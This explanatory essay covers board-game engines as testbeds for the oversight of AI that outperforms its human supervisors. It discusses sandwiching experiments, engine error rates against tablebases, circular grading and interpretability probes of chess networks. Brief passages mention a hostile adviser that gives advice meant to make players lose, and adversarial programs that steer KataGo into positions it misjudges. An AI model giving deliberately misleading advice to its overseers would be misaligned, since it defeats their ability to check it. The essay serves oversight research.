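# Superhuman game-playing systems as testbeds for overseeing AI that exceeds human expertise

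## Why study the oversight of AI with board games?

Scalable oversight means reliably supervising AI systems that exceed their supervisors at the task. It is difficult to study because testing a method of supervision requires a system that knows more than its supervisor and an independent way to check whether the supervisor was right. Chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) offer both. Programs have played all three better than any person for years, and a stronger program, a longer calculation or, in some positions, an exact solution can score moves that no human expert could judge unaided.

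Developers steer AI models partly through human judgement. People rate answers, point out faults or supply correct examples, and training adjusts the model accordingly. This assumes that the supervisor can tell a good answer from a bad one. A supervisor who can't will sometimes reward a mistake because it looks right, and will sometimes change an answer that was already right. She also can't know when to act on what the system tells her. Trying harder may not help much, since someone with no medical training can spend hours comparing two diagnoses and still pick the worse one.

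### Sandwiching, and what games add to it

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to study the oversight of superhuman AI using existing models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and stop once they are convinced they have succeeded. The specialists then check whether they have. If not, the researchers change the method of supervision and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without a specialist's check, since nobody could provide that check for a system that outperforms everyone.

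Bowman and colleagues' own trial was a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on school, university and professional subjects while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. People alone got 57 percent right, the model alone got 66 percent at best, and people with the model got 75 percent. A committee of experts would get an estimated 90 percent. The result is encouraging, but it comes from four people and 100 questions, and the researchers excluded a fifth participant who scored 84 percent unaided. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system would be able to do. When their pooled votes gave an answer 99 percent confidence, that answer was right only 81 percent of the time.

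The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts who direct a model that writes software. But the design only works while somebody in the experiment is better at the task than the model.

Games raise that ceiling. The grandmaster, who would be the specialist in Cotra's scheme, takes the layperson's place, the engine (a program that plays a board game) takes the model's, and results can be checked against a stronger engine or an exact solution. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, chose chess partly because, they argue, the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. They show a position in which most players would continue an attack near the enemy king by capturing with a rook. The engine AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup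 its pieces on the other side of the board, which they say is the only plan that keeps its advantage. A strong human supervisor would quite likely have marked that move down.

### The programs

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*). Deep Blue searched through possible continuations before choosing a move, and used a scoring formula built on grandmasters' knowledge. Computers took much longer to beat top players at Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, experts had thought that even grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away.

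AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, followed in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, starting from only the rules. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero for chess. KataGo, by David Wu, applies a version of the method that needs much less computation to Go, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls it the strongest publicly available Go program of its time. Stockfish descends from the Deep Blue tradition, though its developers have since added a small neural network to its scoring of positions. It is generally considered the strongest chess engine, but *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of Leela with the paper's new network design finished first, ahead of Stockfish, in several computer tournaments.

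### How an AlphaZero-type program chooses a move

The program first feeds the position to a neural network, which has two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, with higher probabilities for more promising moves. The value output is a single number that estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program could stop there and play the move with the highest probability. Researchers call this playing with the network alone, or without search.

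The program uses search to check these first impressions. AlphaZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move along the path. The usual measure of the amount of search is the number of visits, or positions the program examines this way per move.

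The rule for picking which move to follow does most of the work. In the form that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo, the search follows the move with the highest total of

average value + 1.1 × policy probability × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move).

The first part favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visit count grows.

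An invented example shows how this can overturn the network's first choice. Suppose a player can make a quiet move, to which the policy output gives a probability of 0.8, or sacrifice a piece, at 0.2. After 100 visits, 80 have gone to the quiet move, whose average value is 0.1, and 20 to the sacrifice. The search then finds that the sacrifice wins a few moves deeper, and the sacrifice's average value rises to 0.6. The quiet move's total is 0.1 + 1.1 × 0.8 × 10 ÷ 81, or about 0.21. The sacrifice's is 0.6 + 1.1 × 0.2 × 10 ÷ 21, or about 0.70, so it gets the next visit. If the averages hold, it also gets the sixty after that, which brings it to 81 visits against the quiet move's 80. The program plays the move with the most visits, so it sacrifices the piece, whereas the network alone would have chosen the quiet move.

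This also happens in real positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong without search, even though the correct move ranks first partway through the network's computation. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network chooses a quiet move instead. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two, the network gave the correct first move a probability of 5.8 percent. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93 percent of visits went to the correct move.

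Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side always picks its best option and skips any line that cannot change the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish examined about 70 million chess positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand, and that AlphaZero made up for the smaller number by using its neural network to concentrate on the most promising lines. The paper also suggests that MCTS suits a neural network because it averages over many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search can carry a single large error through to the final choice.

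### Self-play

The network acquires its judgement through self-play, which is training on games that the program plays against itself. AlphaZero started with random settings, so its first games were nonsense. It chose every move by a search of 800 visits, and each position then supplied two corrections. Training moved the policy output towards the shares of visits that the search had given to each move, and the value output towards the game's actual result. Leaving aside a term that keeps the network's parameters small, the quantity to minimise is

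(z − v)² − π · log p,

where z is the result, v the value output, π the list of visit shares and p the policy probabilities. The loop works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. Copying the search improves the network, and the better network then guides a better search.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, using thousands of specialised chips. It passed Stockfish after four hours, and in a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The same method had already worked in Go. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

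Self-play matters for oversight because it trains the network without human games, so nothing pushes the network towards ideas that people already have or could easily put into words.

### Measuring the gaps

Players' strength is measured in Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The standard formula, which Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also use to rate AI overseers against the systems they oversee, gives a player who is d points stronger an expected score of

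1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 75 points therefore means an expected score of 0.61, or about six points from ten games. A 200-point lead gives 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a computer-chess rating list from April 2026 that rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. That difference gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.77 against Leela.

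Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a chess network without search that was rated 2895 against people online and 2299 in a tournament of engines. Many imprecise claims that a program is "grandmaster-level" come from ignoring this.

Within one pool, though, the effect of search is plain. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered several versions of the same programs in one tournament:

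| Version | AlphaZero | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output alone | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value output alone (try each legal move, keep the best) | 1992 | 2418 |
| Network with search, 400 visits | 2470 | 2858 |

By the formula, AlphaZero with search should score 0.98 against its own policy output, and Leela should score 0.96. More search keeps helping, but by less and less. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a single self-trained network rose from 1,658 points with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 of those points.

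### The ladder of players

Put together, these give a ladder of players, from someone who barely knows the rules to a player that cannot be wrong.

| Player | Example in chess | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | A beginner | About 500 Elo among people |
| Expert | A grandmaster | Up to about 3000 Elo among people |
| Network alone | Leela's policy output | Far above most amateurs, below the best people |
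| Network with search | Leela with hundreds of visits or more | With enough search, above every person |
| Exact solution | A tablebase, which lists the true result of every position with few pieces | Perfect, for positions of up to six or seven pieces |

In the middle of the ladder, "expert" and "network alone" overlap more than the table suggests. The figures for people are a rough range from Monroe and colleagues. The assessment of Leela's policy output comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which mentions an online bot that passed a rating of 2600 in fast games without any search. Many human experts would lose to that bot.

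The ladder is useful because an experimenter can put almost any player on it in charge of a stronger one and have a third, stronger still, judge the outcome. The supervisor may be a grandmaster, or a weak program that stands in for a novice and can play thousands of games. The helper may even be hostile, as in Miller and colleagues' proposal to give chess players a much stronger adviser that might give advice meant to make them lose. Researchers can also adjust the gap in strength between supervisor and helper by changing the number of visits. The judge is the hardest player to supply. Tablebases cover only the last stage of a chess game, so for nearly every position people care about, the judge is another engine, whose evaluation is an estimate.

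## How far can an engine's verdict serve as the right answer?

Ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers score a judgement. In board games it can come from an exact solution, a much stronger engine or the result of actual play. An exact solution proves that a position is won, drawn or lost, so it can show that even the strongest player made a mistake. A stronger engine can evaluate every position, but its verdict only supports the claim that one move is probably better than another. The result of play shows which of two players does better against the other, but it is weak evidence about any single move, because a player can still win after a bad move if the opponent fails to punish it.

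### Solving a game backwards

An exact solver starts from the end of the game. The game of Chomp is small enough to show how. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. On a two-by-two board the solution takes four steps:

1. If only the poisoned square is left, the player to move loses.
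2. If the poisoned square and one neighbour are left, the player to move takes the neighbour and wins.
3. If the poisoned square and both neighbours are left, every move either takes the poison or hands the opponent the position in step 2. The player to move loses.
4. On the full board, the player to move takes the square diagonally opposite the poison, hands over the position in step 3, and wins.

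Chess endgames can be solved the same way. The solver lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. It repeats this until no new marks appear, and whatever remains unmarked is a draw. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the solver has to solve those first.

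The result is a tablebase. On the chess site Lichess, revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced the first free set to cover all positions with seven pieces. Chess as a whole and Go on the full board remain unsolved. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, was solved exactly in 1988.

### Superhuman play still contains mistakes

Chess and Go have no chance or hidden information, so two perfect players would get the same result every time they started from the same position. Haque, Wei and Müller point out in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) that the best programs must still make mistakes, because their results vary when they play themselves. To count some of these mistakes, Haque and colleagues ran Leela on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces and compared its moves with a tablebase. They counted a move as a mistake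 if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower.

They tested an early, weak Leela network and a strong one, each alone and with a search of 400 visits. With three pieces, the strong network with search made no mistakes at all. These are the combined error rates for the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million positions:

| Network (self-play Elo) | Alone | With 400 visits |
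|---|---|---|
| Weak (1717) | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strong (3062) | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The last figure is one mistake in about 29,000 positions. For most purposes, the verdict of an engine that accurate can serve as the right answer, at least in simple endings. But the average conceals higher error rates in some types of position. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, the strong network alone made mistakes 2 percent of the time.

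Search didn't always help either. In one position, White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a rook. Two king moves win. A third only draws, but the network's value output scored it at 0.91, close to a certain win, and the search kept choosing it until about 12,000 visits. In another position, the network alone preferred the winning move, but searches of up to 1,600 visits chose a different one. The engine returned to the winning move only from 2,700 visits.

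Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) report much higher error rates in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs by self-play on Connect Four and on two sizes of Chomp board, had them play 60 games against themselves in each setting, and checked the moves with exact solvers. Every game contained at least one mistake. The programs chose a best move 78.5 percent of the time in Connect Four, 60.9 percent on the 9-by-10 Chomp board and 47.4 percent on the 10-by-11 board. In one Connect Four game, the program opened in the sixth column instead of the middle, which turned a forced win into a forced loss.

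These figures call for some caution. The Connect Four solver ranks the fastest win and the slowest loss highest, so a move that wins more slowly counts as a miss, which it did not in Haque and colleagues' test. The programs also trained on only 14,000 games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million for chess. They played only against themselves in the reported games, so the study doesn't establish that they were superhuman. It does show that self-play can settle into a competent style that misses the winning plan from the first move.

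The same experiment shows that game results can be misleading labels for positions. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver called lost, so labelling positions by who won would have got those 14 percent backwards. Top chess engines also beat each other. In the Top Chess Engine Championship final of early 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026). That score is good evidence that Stockfish was the stronger player, but we can infer little from it about who stood better at move 30 of any one game.

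### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one side has a material lead but can't convert it, because the defender has closed every way in. A computer-chess forum thread that gflohr started in January 2026, in *Does bounded rationality allow draw-traps against perfect-play-seeking agents?*, discusses a small example. White, whose turn it is, has a king on g1 and a pawn on h2. Black has a king on f3, a bishop on b7 and a pawn on h3. (The letter gives the column, from White's left, and the number the row, from White's side.)

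Black is a bishop ahead and has a pawn two steps from becoming a queen, but White's pawn on h2 blocks it. Black's bishop moves only on light squares and h2 is dark, so it can never attack the white pawn. Black's king could attack it from g3, but the pawn guards that square. The king's other routes to the pawn go through g1 and g2, which White's king guards by staying near the corner. If Black leaves White with no legal move without giving check, the game is a draw by stalemate. Moving White's king to h1 now loses, because Black's king steps to f2, opening the bishop's diagonal and giving checkmate, but moving it to f1 holds the draw.

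A search has trouble with a fortress because it has to stop somewhere and score the positions it has reached, and in nearly every line Black is still a bishop ahead at that point. Black hasn't blundered, and no single reply by White refutes the plan, but the lead never becomes a win. The search can prove the draw only by reaching the point where a player may claim one, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and that can be a hundred half-moves away. To score a fortress correctly, an engine must either search that far or have an evaluation that counts the extra piece as useless.

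Stockfish 17.1 gave Black an advantage of about half a pawn in this position. That error is small, and a tablebase corrects it because there are only five pieces. With more pieces on the board, the errors can be much larger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, using a network Monroe and Chalmers had trained, built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as seven pawns in its favor. For over 100 moves, its score stayed above three pawns, which corresponds to a winning probability of more than 99 percent. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, without any search, assigned a 76 percent probability to a draw and found the only move that held it.

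*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a similar game from April 2025, in which Leela gave up its queen to seal the position while Stockfish's evaluation showed an essentially certain win. Stockfish eventually gave up a rook to break in but failed. The game was drawn after 132 moves, though Stockfish still won the match.

According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, changes to its search let it "evaluate fortresses significantly better than previous versions", though the notes give no success rate. In a game that Ajedrecista (2026) posted to the same forum in *Fortress here?*, Black has a queen against a rook, a bishop and an extra pawn, and doesn't seem able to make progress. Reckless put Black 3.54 pawns ahead after searching 49 million positions. A development version of Stockfish scored the position as almost exactly level, but it had searched 22.5 billion, about 460 times as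 many, so the comparison can't show whether better judgement or more search explains the difference. No tablebase can confirm the draw either, because there are fourteen pieces on the board.

Stockfish 19 has since replaced version 18, and its notes don't mention fortresses. Current engines can recognize some fortresses but may not recognize all of them. Leela's record is also mixed. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that Leela does no better than Stockfish on such positions, but the two tournament games contradict this for at least some fortresses.

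A comment under that post suggests why the weakness lasted so long. Every change to Stockfish has to pass test games against the existing version, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hadn't won enough points to justify the extra code. Developers select an engine for winning games, which is slightly different from what researchers want in an answer key, namely correct verdicts on whatever positions they choose.

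Human experts' judgments are not a safe substitute for an engine's verdict. Surf Wiki describes a 1959 game in which Whitaker sacrificed a rook for a knight, reached what he thought was a fortress and announced a draw. Tablebases show that his opponent had a forced win in 19 moves.

### Making engine labels safer

Engines usually state an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A common way to grade a move is by its centipawn loss, the drop in the engine's score that the move causes. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, use Stockfish 17.1 to compute it as

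loss = min(max(0, score before − score after), 1000),

with both scores from the point of view of the player who moves. They treat a loss below 10 as equal to the engine's own choice, and a loss far above 100 as a blunder. The cap stops a few disasters from dominating the average.

Centipawn loss can be a poor guide to how a move affects the outcome of a game. A player whose advantage falls from 900 centipawns to 500 loses 400 but is probably still winning, while a player whose advantage falls from 150 to 50 loses only 100 and may have given up a win. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a rule of thumb and rely on averaging it over many positions, 500 for each type they test. Averaging is reasonable for comparing players, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether a particular piece of advice was good.

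For single positions, the simplest precaution against engine error is a large margin. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of language models, asks for the closest of five scores spaced 200 centipawns apart, so a modest error in the engine's score seldom changes the right answer. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses only positions where full-strength Stockfish finds a single best move, and leaves out those where that move is an obvious capture. Epoch AI later couldn't establish which version of Stockfish had made the puzzles, so the answer key is hard to reproduce and any known fault in a particular version is hard to trace.

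More search also makes an engine's verdict more reliable. Engines such as Stockfish report their search as a depth, roughly the number of half-moves they look ahead. In one position that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used to test language models, Stockfish put Black 637 centipawns ahead at depth 12. Two of the six models gave scores that amount to a forced checkmate, which seemed far too extreme until Stockfish searched to depth 18 and found a forced checkmate in eight moves.

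No fixed search depth is always enough. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed problem in which White can force checkmate. At depth 30 the engine rated Black ahead by 2.84 pawns, but by depth 39 it rated White ahead. Stockfish concentrates its search on promising branches, and the winning line didn't look promising. Pleiss and colleagues also grade at depth 30, though with a later version of Stockfish. A sensible check is to rerun part of a test set with several times as much search and count how many labels change.

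Researchers can also use only quiet positions, where no capture or check is about to change the balance and the engine's score depends less on where the search stops. This would have excluded Plaskett's puzzle but not fortresses, which are among the quietest positions in chess.

A second engine is useful because different engines fail in different positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the tablebase comparison to a sample of five-piece endings. In drawn positions with a bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish without search erred 7.5 percent of the time and Leela 3.6 percent. In drawn positions with a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish's rate was 0.5 percent and Leela's 3.4 percent. The researchers had limited both engines to about 2850 Elo, so these rates don't describe either at full strength. Even so, the pattern means that looking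 for disagreements between the two is an easy way to find labels that need checking.

### When the system under study marks its own answers

Suppose a program picks the wrong move in 5 out of 100 test positions, and researchers use its choices as the answer key. A student who copies the program in every position scores 100. A better student, who finds the right move in those five positions and copies the program in the rest, scores 95. If the answer key came from an exact solution of the game, the first student would score 95 and the second 100.

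Circular grading measures agreement with the system, including its errors, and penalises anyone who finds a better answer. This problem affects any experiment that tests whether people learned something true from an engine, including the grandmaster study discussed later, which used AlphaZero's own choices as the answers. Such results can still be useful if the system is right far more often than the people taking the test, because moving towards its choices will then usually be an improvement. But circular grading can't reveal that the system taught them one of its mistakes.

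Letting the same engine search longer before it grades removes mistakes that come from stopping too soon, but those that come from the network's evaluation may persist, as in the pawn ending that Leela misjudged up to 12,000 visits.

Checking a label against a second, independent engine is a stronger test. If two engines are each wrong in 5 percent of positions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.25 percent of positions, so a label they agree on is much more reliable than a label from either engine alone. If the second engine repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong in at least 2.5 percent of positions.

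That second case matters for chess, because the usual pair of engines is no longer independent. According to the announcement of Stockfish 19, its developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish still searches in its own way and may catch Leela's errors by calculation. But where neither engine can calculate to the end, their agreement may only mean that Stockfish learned to reproduce Leela's evaluations. Stockfish versions before 12 had no neural network, so they would be a more independent check, though they play less well.

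The choice of test positions also matters. Kong and colleagues trained a second set of programs with an added signal from the exact solver. On the 10-by-11 Chomp board, these programs chose a best move on every turn in all 60 games against themselves, but in only 83 percent of positions reached by random moves. A program that plays well avoids the positions it would misplay, so a test built from its own games can miss its weaknesses even when the answer key is perfect. An opponent may seek out those positions. In Go, people have trained programs specifically to steer KataGo into positions that it misjudges.

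## Which human concepts do game-playing networks contain?

A supervisor can grade an engine's moves without learning how it arrived at them. If she could also tell that the network had detected a weak king or missed a threat, she would have some grounds for trusting or doubting a move she can't judge herself. This is possible only if the network contains concepts she would recognise, which self-play doesn't guarantee.

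### How probing works

Researchers look for a concept with a probe, a simple model that they train to read the concept from a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for AlphaZero in four steps:

1. Label positions. A concept here is a rule that gives every position a number. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while mobility gives a score on a scale. The rules came from the handwritten scoring formula of Stockfish 8, an old version, and from 116 concepts that the researchers wrote themselves. The positions came from 100,000 human games.
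2. Read the activations. The network processes each position, and the researchers record the 16,384 activations of one layer.
3. Fit a linear model. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights that give the smallest squared error, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The network itself doesn't change.
4. Test the probe on 30,000 new positions.

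For concepts on a scale, the test score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² ÷ Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0, which means that a probe with 90 percent accuracy scores 0.8.

The probe has to be simple because the board already contains every fact about the position. A powerful enough probe could work out any concept from the raw board, so we would learn nothing about the network from its success. A linear probe can do little more than take a weighted sum of its inputs. If it does better on layer 10 than on the raw board, the layers in between have made the concept easier to read. McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on an untrained network and on random labels, to check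 that the scores didn't come from the method itself.

### What AlphaZero learns, and when

They repeated the procedure for all 20 layers and at many points in a training run of a million steps. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low throughout the network until about step 32,000. From then on, it rose quickly over the first layers and usually levelled off past the tenth. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in a longer preprint of the same title that, from step 64,000 onwards, a probe could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 by layer 10. Some concepts never became readable. Many of these involve pawns, possibly because pawn features spread over many squares and the penalty leaves the probe only a few weights.

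The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value output from the concepts alone. Material (the pieces each side has) was among the first concepts to matter. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about training step 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn.

Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between successive versions of the program, 100 from each pairing. He concluded that the version from step 16,000 misjudged material, and that the main advance between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. The probes and regressions had put these ideas in roughly the same order as he did, which is good evidence that both methods track something that affects play.

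Networks with similar concepts can still prefer different moves. A second training run developed its concepts in much the same way as the first. But when McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two put about 90 percent of their probability on one reply and the other two put almost as much on a different one. A supervisor could not have predicted a network's reply just from knowing which concepts it contained.

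### Present, used or decisive?

A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. Suppose that in human games the safe kings are nearly always the ones that have castled. A probe for king safety could then score well by detecting whether the king has castled, and the network might use neither fact when it picks a move. Testing the probe on new positions wouldn't reveal the mistake if the same correlation holds there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation.

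To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change something, such as the board or the network's activations, and see whether the output changes. Changing the board is awkward because altering one chess concept can alter others. For example, if a queen shields its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem, but it can put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

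*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Erik Jenner and colleagues, relies on a change of this kind called activation patching. In one of the paper's puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move to g6. The test goes like this:

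1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the right move.
2. Make a slightly different board, for example by removing one piece. The change should greatly affect Leela's output but hardly affect that of a weaker network, so that it targets more than shallow pattern-matching.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but swap in the activations of one square, in one layer, from the altered board.
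4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

The researchers did this for about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and the weaker one doesn't. The destination of the third move (h4 in the example), counting each player's turn as a move, was unusually important. Patching that square in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would have cut it only to about 37 percent.

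They also found a route by which the information travels. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one square draw on the activations of another. In layer 12, a single attention number often controls how much the first move's destination square draws on the third's. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, yet setting this one to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 percent or lower in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third's with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

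Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in such puzzles. They don't show how often it looks ahead in other positions, because Jenner and colleagues picked difficult positions with one clear solution, often a sacrifice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies a great deal between positions.

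Even information that the network uses may not determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles in which the right move ranks first partway through the network but is later overtaken by another. The network looked ahead on these puzzles too. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles, and patching that move's destination square still made the network less likely to choose the right move. But the late layers shifted towards safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations of layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures but caused 129 new ones, so the caution sometimes helps.

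In 97 percent of the failed puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. A supervisor who compared the network's choice with its value ratings would have had reason to doubt nearly all of these moves, even without knowing any chess. The 97 percent figure doesn't measure how often this comparison would raise false alarms in ordinary positions.

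### Tracing a missed mate

Probing and patching require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead broke every layer of a Leela network into small parts and then asked which parts mattered for a given move.

For each part of every layer, they trained a substitute that imitates the part's output by combining a few features from a large stock. For the parts that process each square separately, the substitute computes

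z = the 30 largest entries of (W₁x + b₁), with the rest set to zero,

output ≈ W₂z + b₂,

where x is the input, z lists the strengths of 16,384 possible features, and the W's and b's are learned. Attention gets a similar substitute that also records which squares contributed to each feature. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to stand for one thing. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same kind of situation, on a scale of 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and the network's individual neurons 2.05.

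Some features have an exact meaning, such as one that is active on the player's own pawns and nowhere else. Others are less precise. One seems to mark checkmate threats by the enemy queen, but only 67 percent of its activations fit that description, and it detects only a tenth of such threats. The substitutes capture over 60 percent of the variation in each part's output, but in the worst layers no feature accounts for a sizeable share of it.

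In the main case, White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen from h3. A bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's rook on f7 cannot defend that square because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. Without search, the network solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it spread its probability over three moves and ranked the mate second.

The network did represent information that the mate depends on. When Lin and colleagues cut the attention links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 in three features, the probability the network gave the mating move fell from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. Another feature, which marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its row, was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying that activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, lowered the probability to 9.3 percent.

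They traced the hesitation to White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Deleting the pawn from the board, or only removing the network's "own pawn" feature on that square, made the network choose the mate with confidence:

| Move | Original position | Pawn deleted | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes on g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
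| Queen takes on d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalues defence. The pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields White's king, and they argue that this apparent security makes the network less sensitive to an immediate win. Removing the pawn feature weakened a second feature, linked to queen exchanges, by 37 percent. They infer that the network then treats the queen as unprotected and so favours moving it.

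Removing the pawn feature changed the mate's probability by 62 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the feature matters. The explanation of how it matters is much weaker. When the researchers directly suppressed the queen-exchange feature, at twice the strength needed to remove it, the mate's probability rose by only 3.6 points. And if the network simply favoured moving an unprotected queen, capturing on d7 should also have become more likely, but its probability fell almost to zero.

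The raw scores that the network turns into probabilities suggest a slightly different account, in which the pawn mattered mainly by making the alternatives to mate attractive. Removing the feature raised the mate's score by 1.5, but lowered the pawn capture's by 3.1 and the queen capture's by 4.2. This is partly reasonable, because without the pawn, capturing on g7 would let Black's rook recapture on the same file as White's king. Self-play also rewards a slow win as much as a quick one, so the split would do little harm if the other moves also win.

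This single position can't show how often defensive features keep the network from finding a win, but it fits the pattern that Sandmann and colleagues found across thousands of puzzles, using a different Leela network and a different method.

### Do the deeper layers contain alien concepts?

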